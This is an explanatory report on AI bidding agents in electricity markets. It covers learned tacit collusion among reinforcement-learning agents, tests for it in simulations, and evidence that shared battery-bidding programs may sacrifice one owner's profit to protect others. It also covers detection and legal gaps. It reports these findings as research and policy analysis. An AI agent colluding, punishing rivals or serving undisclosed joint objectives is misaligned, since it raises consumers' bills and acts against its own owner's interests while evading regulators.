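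The weakness of this approach is that the operator must estimate costs. It can check a gas plant's fuel price, but for a battery it would have to decide whose price forecast is reasonable. If its estimate is too low, the operator may force the battery to sell in the afternoon, leaving it empty for a worse shortage in the evening. Baselines raise the same problem, because recovering an unjustified payment requires estimating what the household would have used if the agent had behaved differently.

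A regulator can require companies to return unjustified profits whether or not they were at fault, and penalise only those that were. North American grid reliability standards work partly in this way. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), companies can face penalties for both intentional and unintentional violations, but the enforcer's treatment of them depends partly on management's involvement, cooperation with investigators and whether they have a compliance programme. In American Efficient's case, FERC relied on two breaches of the market operators' rules as well as the manipulation rule, and treated each as an independent basis for its order.

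This division seems the most defensible, because it neither lets a company profit from its agent's mistakes nor treats every mistake as fraud. But returning the money doesn't deter companies enough when regulators miss most cases. If regulators detect one case in four, a company that gains $100 each time returns $100 and keeps $300 over four cases. It would have to pay $400 for the detected case to remove the incentive. Penalties therefore need to exceed the gain, even for companies that were careless and never intended to break a rule.

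Penalties also come too late to train an agent. American Efficient entered these markets in 2014, and FERC issued its order twelve years later. A fine that late can influence the agent's earlier behavior only if the owner anticipates it and changes the reward, adds a check or limits what the agent may do.

Local markets may fall outside much of this law. FERC's authority covers wholesale electricity, so a trade between two American neighbours would probably fall under state regulation. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, no state utility commission had specifically addressed the use of AI in utilities' operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination of AI in the energy industry. A community that installs trading agents before its regulator has rules for them will have to write its own rules against withholding energy and inflating baselines.

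## Tacit collusion between separately trained agents

Seller A in the three-seller market raised the price on its own by withholding 20 MW. In tacit collusion, several sellers keep prices high together without any agreement. Each avoids undercutting the others because doing so would lose it money later. Learning agents might learn to do this by trial and error, without their owners wanting it or even noticing.

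### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose two sellers can each produce 100 MW at a cost of $20 per MWh. Demand is 100 MW, and the next cheapest supply costs $90 per MWh. Neither seller makes a profit if both offer at $20, but if both offer at $80, they split the sales equally and each makes a profit of $3,000 an hour.

Either seller could do better for one hour by offering at $79. It would sell all 100 MW and earn $5,900, a gain of $2,900. But if its rival then offers at $20 for the next two hours, the first seller loses $3,000 in each of them. Undercutting doesn't pay when

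*gain now < γ × L + γ² × L + … + γⁿ × L*

where L is the profit lost in each period of punishment, n is the number of those periods, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the two bad hours count as a loss of $5,910, so the seller should leave its offer at $80. With γ at 0.5, they count as only $2,250, and undercutting pays.

The arrangement therefore requires patience and memory, because a seller that can't recall earlier prices can't respond to a price cut. It doesn't require sellers to understand what they are doing. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studied simple simulated markets and found that the most successful algorithms learned "win-stay lose-shift", which roughly means keeping a price that was profitable and changing one that wasn't. In the example, a seller following this rule lowers its offer after an hour without sales, then raises it again because the low price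 earns nothing, which looks from outside like punishment followed by forgiveness.

### Other causes of the same high price

If the two owners had met and agreed on $80, they would have formed an explicit cartel, which competition law prohibits. The price and bids could be the same as under tacit collusion.

Unlike tacit collusion, withholding by one seller is profitable whether or not its rivals cooperate. Neither seller in this example has the market power to do this, because a seller that offered at $80 alone would sell nothing.

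The agents may also have learned badly. An agent might stay at $80 because it rarely tried $79 while its rival was at $80, and so never learned that the lower price earns more. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this "spurious" collusion and reserve "genuine" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments.

| Cause of the high price | Would a more competitive offer pay at once? | Would rivals punish it? | Did people agree? |
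|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding by one seller | No | Makes no difference | No |
| Explicit cartel | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Tacit collusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poor learning | Yes | No | No |

Some researchers use the term more broadly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), for example, applies "algorithmic collusion" to any price above the competitive level. Consumers overpay in every row of the table, but the remedy depends on the cause. Owners of badly trained agents also lose money, so they have a reason to fix them, while owners of colluding agents do not.

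### Why electricity markets are exposed

In September 2025, the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the NEM, published *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff working paper dated July 2024 (WattClarity, *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’*, 2025).

The paper found that the NEM has most of the conditions that help collusion. A megawatt-hour from one plant is as good as one from another, so sellers compete almost entirely on price. The ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80% of the NEM's electricity in 2023, and a new plant can take more than three years to build and connect. Customers hardly reduce their consumption when the wholesale price rises. Congested lines can also temporarily leave a region with only a few effective competitors, even if the market as a whole has many.

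Sellers also interact frequently and have detailed information about the market. In 2021 the NEM moved from half-hour to five-minute settlement, so sellers now compete in six times as many rounds a day. AEMO publishes detailed data on network limits with its forecasts, and commercial software can process these data to let a company virtually see its competitors' expected output for the rest of the day. A seller can therefore detect a rival's price cut within minutes and respond in the next round.

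Generators can collude without changing their bids dramatically. In one AEMC illustration, each generator withholds 10% of the quantity in its seven lowest price bands, and the clearing price rises for everything they still sell. If one generator stops withholding, the others lose little because they have withheld only a small share of their output.

Many generators sell much of their output in advance at a fixed price, which reduces what they would gain from collusion. If a company generates 100 MW and has fixed the price of 80 MW, a $50/MWh rise in the spot price earns it an extra $1,000 an hour, compared with $5,000 if it had no contracts. AEMC staff expect contracts to reduce the risk of collusion on balance, but less so over time, because the price of new contracts would rise along with expected spot prices.

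The paper documents no case of bidding agents colluding in the NEM. It describes an opportunity for collusion, much as the British review warned of an opportunity to inflate baselines.

### Earlier experiments with prices and batteries

Most of the debate goes back to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*. They let two Q-learning agents set prices for similar products in a simulated market. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices of the previous period. The researchers measured the result as

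*profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means that the two firms earn as much as a single monopolist would. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain lay between 70% and 90%. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its own price for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level.

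The agents competed when collusion couldn't work. The gain fell to 16% when the discount factor was 0.35 instead of 0.95, and agents without memory also priced close to the competitive level. This supports the view that patience and memory sustained the high prices. The gain was smaller but still substantial with three or four firms.

However, the agents learned very slowly. With typical settings they needed 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years in a market that clears every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues regard the time scale as an open issue.

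*Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2020) studies a few independent agents that traded energy stored in batteries and learned only from past prices and their own profits. The agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin suggest that this may have happened because the agents explored too little, rather than because they were too clever, and that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the agents are learning.

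### Four generators on a seven-bus network

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, studied tacit collusion in a simulated market that includes power lines. The network has seven buses (connection points) and four generators that can produce between 35 and 42 MW each. They adapted it from an earlier study, in which the market was designed to make strong collusion possible. Demand does not respond to price.

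In each round, a generator's agent chooses one number, the slope β of its bid stack. The software divides the plant's capacity into 12 equal blocks and prices each block at

*bid = true cost + β × position of the block in the stack*

where the position runs from nearly 0 for the first block to nearly 1 for the last. If the plant's cost is €20 per MWh and β is 120, the first block costs €25 and the last €135. With β at 0, the agent offers everything at cost. It can't bid below cost, and β can't exceed 4,000.

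The market then clears, with a separate price at each bus. Each agent sees its own output and profit, and all seven prices, but not the other agents' bids or profits. It bases its next choice on a record of these results and its own earlier bids.

The researchers trained the agents with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning method for actions that can take any value in a range. Each market cleared 100,000 times, or about a year of five-minute intervals. The agents bid at random for the first 4,000 rounds, and the random variation in their later bids gradually disappeared, so their bids in the last 10,000 rounds reflect what they had learned.

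During training, the critic networks that estimated each agent's future profit could use information about the whole market. The trained agents bid without this information and without communicating. But real competitors would be unlikely to share such information during training, so the experiment doesn't establish that agents trained by separate companies would learn the same behavior.

### When did prices rise?

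Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested 18 markets. They combined three levels of demand with three sets of generation costs and ran every combination with and without line limits. They compared the resulting prices with those in a market where everyone bids at cost:

*price markup = (observed price − competitive price) ÷ competitive price*

A price of €30 where competition would give €20 is a markup of 0.5. The researchers describe the markups as modest without line limits and substantially higher with line limits, but they plot them in a chart without stating the values. They also don't quantify the increase in profits in the text.

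Generating capacity helps explain the effect of line limits. Total demand was 66, 85 or 96 MW, and any three generators together could produce at least 115 MW, so no generator was indispensable without line limits. Those limits could make one generator the only one able to deliver the last few megawatts to a particular place.

When the limits applied, markups increased with demand and were higher when the generators' costs were similar. Without the limits, neither factor had a clear effect.

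Markups can have causes other than collusion, so the researchers tested for collusion only in markets where bids were fairly stable but not all at the maximum, and where at least one agent could have earned more immediately by bidding differently. Three markets met these criteria, all with line limits. None had high demand or equal costs, the conditions under which markups were highest. Because the tests cover only the most suspicious cases, their success rate can't be generalized to electricity markets as a whole.

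### Three tests for collusion

In the punishment test, the researchers take over one agent after training and, in every round, make it submit the most profitable bid against its rivals' latest bids. If the agents are colluding, the rivals should lower their bids, reducing that agent's profit, and then return to their old bids.

The short-sight test retrains the agents with a very low discount factor and hardly any memory. If patience and memory had sustained the high prices, bids should fall.

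The profitability test starts from the learned bids and lets each agent in turn switch to the bid that earns it the most immediate profit against the others' current bids. If the agents are colluding, the first to switch should earn more at first but end up with less than they earned under the learned bids as the others respond.

| Market | Did rivals punish and then relent? | What did short-sighted agents do? | Did deviation pay at first and cost more later? |
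|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | Bids did not consistently fall, but punishment disappeared | Generally |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Yes, two of three rivals | Bids did not consistently fall, but punishment disappeared | Yes, for all agents |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | Bids stayed close to the original level, with no punishment | No |

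In the second market, one generator kept its bids high and left the other two to punish the deviation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that this generator was free-riding, since its rivals could make the deviation unprofitable without its help. In the third market, the generator that deviated kept its extra profit. The researchers conclude that the two low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion and that the third reflects market power from the network.

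The short-sight test supports this conclusion less well than the researchers' summary suggests. They had expected lower prices and profits, but no market met that standard. They counted the low-demand markets as supportive because the punishment disappeared, but that was likely anyway, since an agent with no record of past rounds has almost nothing to react to.

The persistence of high bids is also a problem for the collusion explanation. If the threat of punishment had kept prices up, removing it should have lowered them. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou reply that line limits gave even short-sighted agents enough market power to bid high, and they accept that this power accounts for part of the original markup. But the short-sighted agents may also have learned badly. If they could have raised their immediate profits by bidding lower, market power alone can't explain their bids. The paper doesn't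 report checking this.

The profitability test can't rule out poor learning either. Agents that had overlooked the benefits of undercutting would also gain when they first tried it and lose once everybody did. The evidence for collusion therefore rests mainly on the punishment test, in which rivals changed their bids in the predicted way and later changed them back. This response supports collusion, but it doesn't show how much of the markup the punishment caused.

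The market was also unusually predictable because demand, costs and line limits never changed. Any change in prices therefore had to come from another agent's bid. In a real market, cloud cover or a plant outage can move the price just as much, which makes a rival's price cut harder to recognize. The researchers do not report repeating the runs with different random seeds, and they call their results an "alarm bell" rather than conclusive.

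### Are the results an artefact of how agents learn?

Sceptics argue that many simulated agents only appear to collude. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) offers evidence that the high profits can come from too little exploration, and that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. An abstract for a conference talk, *Less than meets the eye* (2024), attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishment to agents that experiment at the same time and are slow to change what they have learned. On this view, the agents do behave in a punishing way, but that behavior isn't why prices stay high.

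Calvano and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in their 2023 study by comparing two ways to explore. In "optimistic initialization", an agent starts by greatly overestimating the profit from every price and tries each one until the results lower its estimate. It may try a good price while its rival happens to be undercutting it, and then never try that price again. In the other method, the agent tries prices at random, often at first and then less and less.

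In a market where the product cost 1 to produce and the monopoly price was 2, optimistic agents settled on high prices even without memory. This collusion was spurious, because agents without memory could not punish price cuts. Memoryless agents that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price that still made a profit. When the random explorers had memory and enough patience, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts. Poor exploration can therefore produce spurious collusion, but it doesn't explain every case. The 2024 criticism came later, and the two sides still disagree about what causes the punishment.

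Another objection is that the experiments use the wrong algorithms. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), there is little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. Studies of newer methods have produced conflicting results. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) found that PPO and DQN generally settled closer to competitive prices than older Q-learning did, and that markets with a mix of the two were less likely to have high prices.

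*By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) used the same two methods with three or five sellers and found average prices above the monopoly price. Hiding competitors' prices from the agents made no significant difference. The paper calls the outcome collusive, but both results look more like poor learning, because pricing above the monopoly level reduces the sellers' joint profit, and an agent that can't see a rival's price can't easily punish a price cut.

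The long training time is a weaker objection than it used to be. The 2023 study by Calvano and colleagues cites research in which another family of methods learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning. Companies can also do the slow part of the training in a simulator, although the agent may then meet rivals in the market that are quite different from the simulated ones.

Most experiments also involve only two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that economic theory and laboratory experiments both suggest collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. Collusion should therefore be less of a concern in a market with ten well-connected competitors than in one that congestion has divided into small regions.

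Other researchers question whether collusion needs punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical study, finds that Q-learning firms can get locked into high prices without it, and calls this "naive collusion". A regulator that looks only for punishment would miss such cases, although customers pay just as much.

Evidence from real markets is limited but worrying. German petrol stations that adopted pricing software raised their margins by 9% on average, and by nearly 30% where only two stations competed, according to a 2020 study cited by AEMC staff. *Learning to Charge More* reports that a later version of that research found an increase only where a station had a competitor. If the software had only helped owners judge demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. But the data can't show what happened inside the software, and petrol stations don't face power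 line limits or sell their output through a central auction.

### Finding collusion in a live market

A researcher can force a simulated generator to undercut its rivals, but a regulator can't easily do this in a working market. The regulator could wait for a natural test, such as a new seller entering the market, but other conditions may change at the same time.

The bid data alone are hard to interpret. In the June quarter of 2025, large batteries set the NEM price at an average of $478 per MWh, up from $245 a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Australia Warned of AI Collusion Risks in Power Market, AEMC Report Finds* (2025). Collusion could cause such a jump, but so could tight supply in the hours when batteries sell. The volume of data also makes interpretation harder. AEMC staff cite an analysis that counted well over a million NEM bids in October 2021.

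Inspecting the software may not show whether agents can learn to collude. AEMC staff cite research showing that a list of an algorithm's inputs isn't enough to tell. Retraining the agents to see whether high prices return would reveal more, but companies would have to discard what their agents had learned. As a more modest step, the staff suggest labelling bids to show whether AI or automatic rebidding software produced them, so that regulators could compare the two groups.

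### Why competition law may not apply

Competition law generally looks for an agreement or some other form of coordination between companies. Courts have good reason to require one, because sellers can't avoid noticing the market price and a court could hardly order them to ignore it when they set their own. Messages between the two sellers in the opening example about the $80 price would be evidence of a cartel, but if their agents arrived at $80 by trial and error, investigators may find only the bids.

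According to *Learning to Charge More*, all the algorithmic pricing cases brought in the United States so far have fitted the traditional model of an agreement. Schlechtinger and colleagues explain that German and EU law generally treats a collusive market outcome as neutral if nobody can identify coordination behind it.

Australian law is also uncertain. AEMC staff rely on a 2021 article by J. Chan, which argues that the country's competition act doesn't prohibit algorithmic collusion in the NEM. It is unclear whether the bans on cartels, concerted practices and misuse of market power cover it, and no court had ruled on algorithmic pricing at the time. The electricity rules also leave a gap, because they forbid false or misleading bids but an agent can collude without misleading anyone. A generator may change its bid because of an expectation it genuinely holds, even an unreasonable one.

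Chan proposes a wider ban on concerted practices. A company would be liable if later economic analysis pointed to collusion and the company had been aware of the conduct but taken no reasonable steps to prevent it. An owner who saw its agent repeatedly punish price cuts and left it running would risk liability. However, like a strict knowledge requirement in fraud law, the awareness requirement could reward owners who never check what their agents are doing.

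Chan also wants generators to notify the competition regulator when they change their algorithms. AEMC staff doubt this would be easy, because it is hard to define which changes matter, and a company may not understand how a change affects competition. Learning agents make the problem worse because their behavior can change without anyone editing the code.

REMIT's ban on securing an artificial price might cover some tacit collusion, because it doesn't require an agreement between sellers. But a regulator would have to show that the price was artificial, and a company could argue that its agent had only responded to the market.

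AEMC staff recommended a working group with the competition and energy regulators, but did not endorse a new offence. They also advised publishing only as much market information as efficient bidding requires, for example by delaying the publication of past bids. A delay would make it harder for agents to monitor one another, but also harder for outsiders to spot suspicious patterns quickly.

They consider the most effective measures to be those that strengthen competition, such as easier entry for new generators, more responsive demand and fewer network bottlenecks. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's results support reducing bottlenecks, since markups were much lower without line limits. A new line or a well-placed battery could reduce prices without anyone having to prove whether the sellers were colluding or each using its own market power.

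## Competing batteries that share one bidding program

Each of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's four generators had a separate agent, and those agents could coordinate only by reacting to prices. Competing companies can also buy bidding services from the same supplier. A single program then calculates bids for several competitors, so it could coordinate them without learning, rewards or punishments.

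Suppose companies X and Y each own a battery in the same region and use the same bidding program. The program's default settings may make both batteries raise their offers when their charge runs low. The program may also give both the same forecast, so if it predicts a price of $300 at 7 p.m., both hold back energy at 5 p.m. In either case, their offers rise and fall together even though the program maximizes each company's profit separately.

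A program that maximized the companies' joint profit would hold back some of X's energy whenever the higher price earned Y more than the lost sales cost X. X would then be giving up profit for a competitor, possibly without knowing it. Bids that move together can't prove this, because shared settings and forecasts produce the same pattern. Proving it requires evidence that the program passed up profit for one owner because doing so increased a competitor's profit.

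Shared forecasts can still raise consumers' bills. In a simple model, Eschenbaum shows that when fewer providers serve a market, prices respond more strongly to scarcity while the average price stays the same. Suppose consumers use 100 MWh in a quiet hour and 200 MWh in a busy one. At prices of $50 and $150, they pay $35,000. At $40 and $160, the average price is still $100, but they pay $36,000 because they use more energy in the expensive hour.

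### Two suppliers and most of the batteries

AEMO's registration data don't show which program bids for which battery. Eschenbaum used company filings, public statements and the software that manufacturers usually sell with their hardware to identify the provider for 6.64 GW of battery capacity in the NEM. Tesla's Autobidder runs 2.32 GW of this and Fluence's Mosaic runs 2.19 GW, together about two-thirds.

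One provider can have an even larger share within a region:

| Region | Largest provider | Share of known-provider capacity | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Fluence | 63% | 4,620 |
| Queensland | Tesla | 59% | 4,180 |
| Victoria | Tesla | 57% | 4,140 |
| South Australia | AGL's in-house system | 29% | 2,010 |

The index is the sum of the squares of the providers' percentage shares. Five equal providers would give 2,000, and a single provider 10,000.

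Large batteries with different owners use the same bidding program, Mosaic. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Fluence to use Mosaic technology for 3.6GWh of Akaysha BESS in Australia* (2024), Akaysha Energy chose it for three projects, including the 850 MW Waratah Super Battery. Tilt Renewables was already using it for a 100 MW battery in Victoria.

### When charge levels became public

On 1 July 2025, under a reform called Enhanced Reserve Information, AEMO began publishing how much energy batteries hold. Traders can now see each region's combined state of charge for the latest five-minute interval and each battery's state of charge from the previous trading day. Before the reform, they had to infer their rivals' charge from market data.

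Eschenbaum compared how closely the behavior of pairs of batteries was correlated before and after the reform. A correlation of 1 means that two batteries' behavior always changed in step, and 0 means that the changes were unrelated. "Bid level" means how high in the ten price bands a battery placed the energy it offered.

| Pair of batteries | Bid level before | Bid level after | Timing of revisions before | Timing of revisions after |
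|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

The timing figures show that the programs influence when batteries revise their bids. Batteries with the same provider often revised their bids at the same time, even in different regions, while batteries with different providers rarely did. This may only mean that each program updates all its bids on one schedule.

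The evidence on bid levels is weaker. Eschenbaum reports that same-provider batteries in one region became more synchronized after the reform relative to those in different regions. This is because the correlation between regions fell, while the correlation within a region barely changed.

The reform also seems to have helped batteries bid better. Eschenbaum tested small changes to a sample of energy bids. Before the reform, at least one change would have earned the owner more than $1 extra in 21.7% of cases, compared with 8.8% afterwards. Publishing charge levels may therefore help owners use their stored energy well, but it may also give a shared program a clearer signal for all its batteries to follow.

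### A test for sacrificed profit

To look for sacrificed profit, Eschenbaum tested whether batteries would have earned more by offering more energy at the market price. He used data from April 2025 to February 2026 and studied the hours from 4 to 10 p.m. in regions where competing owners used the same provider. Only 12 Autobidder batteries and seven Mosaic batteries met his conditions.

He first estimated what each battery's stored energy was worth. His model works backwards from 10 p.m. and uses the previous 90 days of market data to calculate what another megawatt-hour could earn later in the day. He then took capacity that the battery had offered just above the market price and moved 10%, 25% or 50% of it into the price band where the market had cleared. He cleared the market again with an open-source copy of AEMO's dispatch calculation, leaving everyone else's bids unchanged. When he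 ran this copy on the real bids, its median error was 5 cents per MWh.

Suppose X sells 40 MW for an hour at $150 per MWh, and each megawatt-hour would be worth $100 if X kept it for later. X gains $2,000 by selling now. If it sold another 10 MW, the price would fall to $144, and its gain would rise to 50 × $44 = $2,200. Y, which is selling 50 MW, would lose 50 × $6 = $300. A program that worked only for X should sell the extra 10 MW, but one that gave Y's profit equal weight should not, because the two companies together would lose $100.

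The weight λ measures how far the bids seem to take account of other owners' batteries with the same provider:

*unexplained gain = max(owner's gain − λ × other owners' loss, 0)*

At λ = 0, the bids ignore the other owners' profits. At λ = 1, those profits count as much as the owner's own. The result also depends on how much Y is selling:

| λ | Unexplained gain if Y sells 50 MW | Unexplained gain if Y sells 20 MW |
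|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $200 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $140 |
| 1 | $0 | $80 |

The test finds the λ between 0 and 1 that minimizes the sum of the squared unexplained gains. If the two columns were the only observations, raising λ from 0 to 1 would reduce this sum by 92%, from 80,000 to 6,400.

### What the test found

Eschenbaum tested 46,677 changes to energy bids and grouped them by the provider's share of the battery capacity offered within one price band of the market price.

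| Provider's share | λ for Tesla | Improvement for Tesla | λ for Fluence | Improvement for Fluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |
| 70–80% | 0.31 | 9.2% | 0.00 | under 0.1% |

He concludes that batteries pass up profits to protect other owners who use the same provider, but only once that provider's share reaches roughly 30%. Above 70%, he had too few intervals with several owners to draw a conclusion.

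How much λ improves the fit matters more than its value. At a share of 20–30%, λ is also 1 but explains almost nothing. Even in the strongest group, counting the other owners' losses removes only 27.8% of the squared unexplained gains. The batteries therefore missed a lot of profit for reasons that λ doesn't explain, so an estimate near 1 doesn't mean that they bid like a single merged company.

Another check by Eschenbaum supports this reading. He randomly reassigned the other owners' losses among the trial changes, which should remove any real connection between the two. For Tesla, λ still came out at 1 in more than half of the shuffles, but the improvement was nearly always below about 5%.

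The 30% threshold is also less certain than it looks. In the example, a smaller Y loses less, so its losses account for less of X's restraint even when the program counts them in full. Eschenbaum argues that his sample below 30% was large enough to reveal an improvement like those found above it, but we would expect a smaller improvement there. Y's smaller losses can't easily explain Tesla's jump from 0.5% to 25.2%, but Fluence's rise is more gradual. The groups also differ by region, since Tesla's share was between 30% and 70% in 98% of Queensland's evening intervals.

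The same test found no effect in the markets for frequency services, but this result is not very informative because these markets provide about 0.1% of the batteries' evening revenue. Across all 2,804 trial changes, the effect on other owners with the same provider totaled less than $5, compared with $559,000 in the energy market. With amounts this small, joint and separate optimization would produce nearly the same bids.

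### Could something else explain the restraint?

X might hold back because its owner benefits from high prices in some other way, such as by owning a wind farm. Y's losses could still seem to explain X's restraint, because every battery that is selling loses more money when the price falls further. To test for this, Eschenbaum replaced the same-provider batteries with "placebo coalitions", groups of other providers' batteries that matched them in number and capacity. He drew 500 such groups for each provider, and none improved the fit as much as the real group.

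For Fluence, the real group improved the fit by 9.7%, compared with an average of 2.1% for the placebo groups. For Tesla, the figures were 19.6% and 13.2%, so about two-thirds of the improvement also appeared with batteries that didn't share the program. The test supports a link to the provider, but the improvements in the main results probably overstate how strong that link is, especially for Tesla.

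Owners might also hold back energy because of costs missing from the model, such as battery wear or warranty limits. Eschenbaum calculated the constant extra cost needed to match the improvement from λ. For Fluence, it was between $8 and $28 per MWh, depending on the provider's share. For Tesla, it was $16 in one group and $59 in another, and no constant cost was enough in the remaining two groups.

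He considers such costs implausible because nearly all of them are at least $11, the most his estimates of stored energy's value changed when he varied the calculation's precision. But that figure measures numerical error, so it is weak evidence of what wear costs an owner. His published values suggest the model allows only about $1 per MWh for wear. If a battery costs $200,000 per MWh of capacity to replace and lasts 8,000 full cycles, each MWh it discharges uses up $25 of its value. That cost could match the improvement in three of Fluence's four groups but only one of Tesla's. It wouldn't explain why the real groups did better than the placebo groups.

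Hindsight could also bias the test, because it uses the actual price, which nobody knew when the program submitted its bid. If hindsight had created the effect, the effect should be strongest for bids submitted long before dispatch. But Eschenbaum found that Tesla's improvement was 19.8% for bids submitted in the last 15 minutes and zero for those submitted more than an hour ahead.

This is a good answer for the current price, but the decision to save energy also depends on prices later in the evening. If Mosaic forecasts a price spike at 9 p.m. that Eschenbaum's model doesn't predict, all of Mosaic's batteries might hold back at 6 p.m., and each could appear to be sacrificing profit for the others. The placebo groups can't rule this out, because batteries from other providers wouldn't share the forecast.

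### What it costs consumers

To estimate the cost, Eschenbaum compared the actual price with the price after the change that would have earned the battery's owner the most. The median difference was $1.28 per MWh and the average was $2.70. In a region using 6,000 MW, an extra $2.70 for five minutes costs consumers $1,350. Scaling this up to all evening peaks in a year gives a total of 5.5 million Australian dollars, of which he attributes $3.1 million to Tesla's program and $2.4 million to Fluence's. That is about 50 cents a year for each of the NEM's 11 million customers.

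Each sacrifice was also small. In 708 sampled cases, as in the example, selling more would have earned the owner less than it would have cost other owners with the same provider. The owner gave up about $40 each time, and the other owners kept about $77.

The true cost could be higher or lower than the estimate. Eschenbaum calls the estimate conservative because it changes only one battery's bid at a time, and several batteries together could move the price further. The same conduct could also affect the price more often as storage grows. But the calculation keeps all other bids fixed, although competitors would probably respond. It also ignores that a battery that sells more at 6 p.m. has less left to lower the price at 8 p.m., and it attributes the entire price difference to the shared program, even though λ accounts for only part of the missed profit.

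### What Tesla and Fluence say

Both companies discussed collusion in their submissions in March 2026, when the AER was reviewing its guidelines on bid changes. The first version of Eschenbaum's study appeared four months later, so the submissions don't respond to its results, but they do address some of its assumptions.

Tesla (2026) says Autobidder can't coordinate with other batteries without explicit human input, and offered to show regulators how the program works internally. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) describes Mosaic as a program that forecasts prices with machine learning and then optimizes bids within the customer's limits. Fluence contrasts this approach with reinforcement learning and denies that bidding systems in the NEM are prone to collusion or converging bids.

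Fluence's argument is stronger against learned collusion than against joint optimization, because a conventional optimizer could coordinate its customers' batteries if its objective included all their profits. To settle the question, a regulator would need to know whether Mosaic optimizes for each customer separately and what data it shares between customers.

Fluence also disputes that owners rarely change the program's bids. It says traders commonly add limits during the day and can enter bids by hand. It cites several high-price days in June 2025, when many batteries changed their bids less often than usual and used a narrower range of prices. Eschenbaum excluded six days with extreme prices, four of them in June 2025, so Fluence's best examples may fall outside his data. If traders also intervened on ordinary evenings, they may have chosen some of the restraint he attributes to software.

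A supplier's contracts could give it a reason to favour joint profits. According to its *Energy Support* page, Tesla offers customers a guaranteed minimum revenue and a share of any earnings above it. If Tesla keeps the rest, it benefits when its customers earn more in total. In the example, a supplier that received 10% of both companies' profits would lose $10 if X sold the extra 10 MW. This doesn't show that Autobidder bids to raise joint profits. The study used only bids and market results, without access to the software's code or objectives.

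### How reliable is the provider map?

The study is a working paper, and its results depend on a list of providers that one researcher compiled by hand. Eschenbaum marks seven of Tesla's 14 batteries as "probable" rather than confirmed, mostly because owners of Tesla hardware usually also take its software. In Victoria, he confirmed Autobidder for only one of the five batteries assigned to it, so every pair of competing Tesla customers there includes at least one probable assignment. He marks only one of Fluence's batteries as probable.

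The map also can't show when an owner switched programs. Some of the supposedly competing owners may also have business ties. The map lists Eku Energy as a participant in two Victorian batteries that use Mosaic, one with ENGIE and the other with Shell Energy. If the study counts these batteries as competitors, some of the apparent coordination by software might come from Eku's involvement in both.

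### What ownership figures miss

Competition authorities usually measure concentration from what each company owns. If four companies each own one of four equal batteries, the ownership index, which sums the squared percentage shares, is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If three of them use the same bidding program, the provider index, which groups the batteries by program provider, is 75² + 25² = 6,250. Eschenbaum found that provider concentration was more than twice owner concentration in Queensland and Victoria, the two regions that supplied 73% of the intervals behind his main result.

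In a separate submission on market misconduct law, Fluence argues that batteries are increasing competition because many new companies are entering a market that a few large ones used to dominate. That is true of ownership, but Fluence's WattClarity article, *The growing NEM BESS fleet*, explains that these newcomers need trading tools and that dozens of market participants use Mosaic. An ownership index also doesn't change when a battery owner switches programs or one software supplier buys another, although either could put many more bids under a single provider's control.

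A provider index has the opposite weakness, because it can overstate concentration. If a program optimizes for each customer separately and keeps their data apart, its customers may be as independent as companies that use the same spreadsheet software. The provider shares in the study also cover only batteries, not the gas and hydro plants that can limit the price.

New software suppliers could reduce the concentration. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* argues that barriers to entry are relatively low and names Optigrid and Hachicko as newer competitors. But if a large provider did raise its customers' joint profits, they would have a reason to stay, so new suppliers alone might not solve the problem.

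The AER proposed a label for automated bid changes, much like the one AEMC staff had suggested. Tesla and Fluence opposed it, and Fluence predicted that many participants would label every bid. The regulator also couldn't use the label to identify competitors that share a program. It could identify them from a confidential register of each battery's software provider, which would replace the least certain part of Eschenbaum's data. A provider's high share in that register wouldn't prove coordination, but the AER could use it to decide whose software to examine first.

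## Oversight while the agent is running

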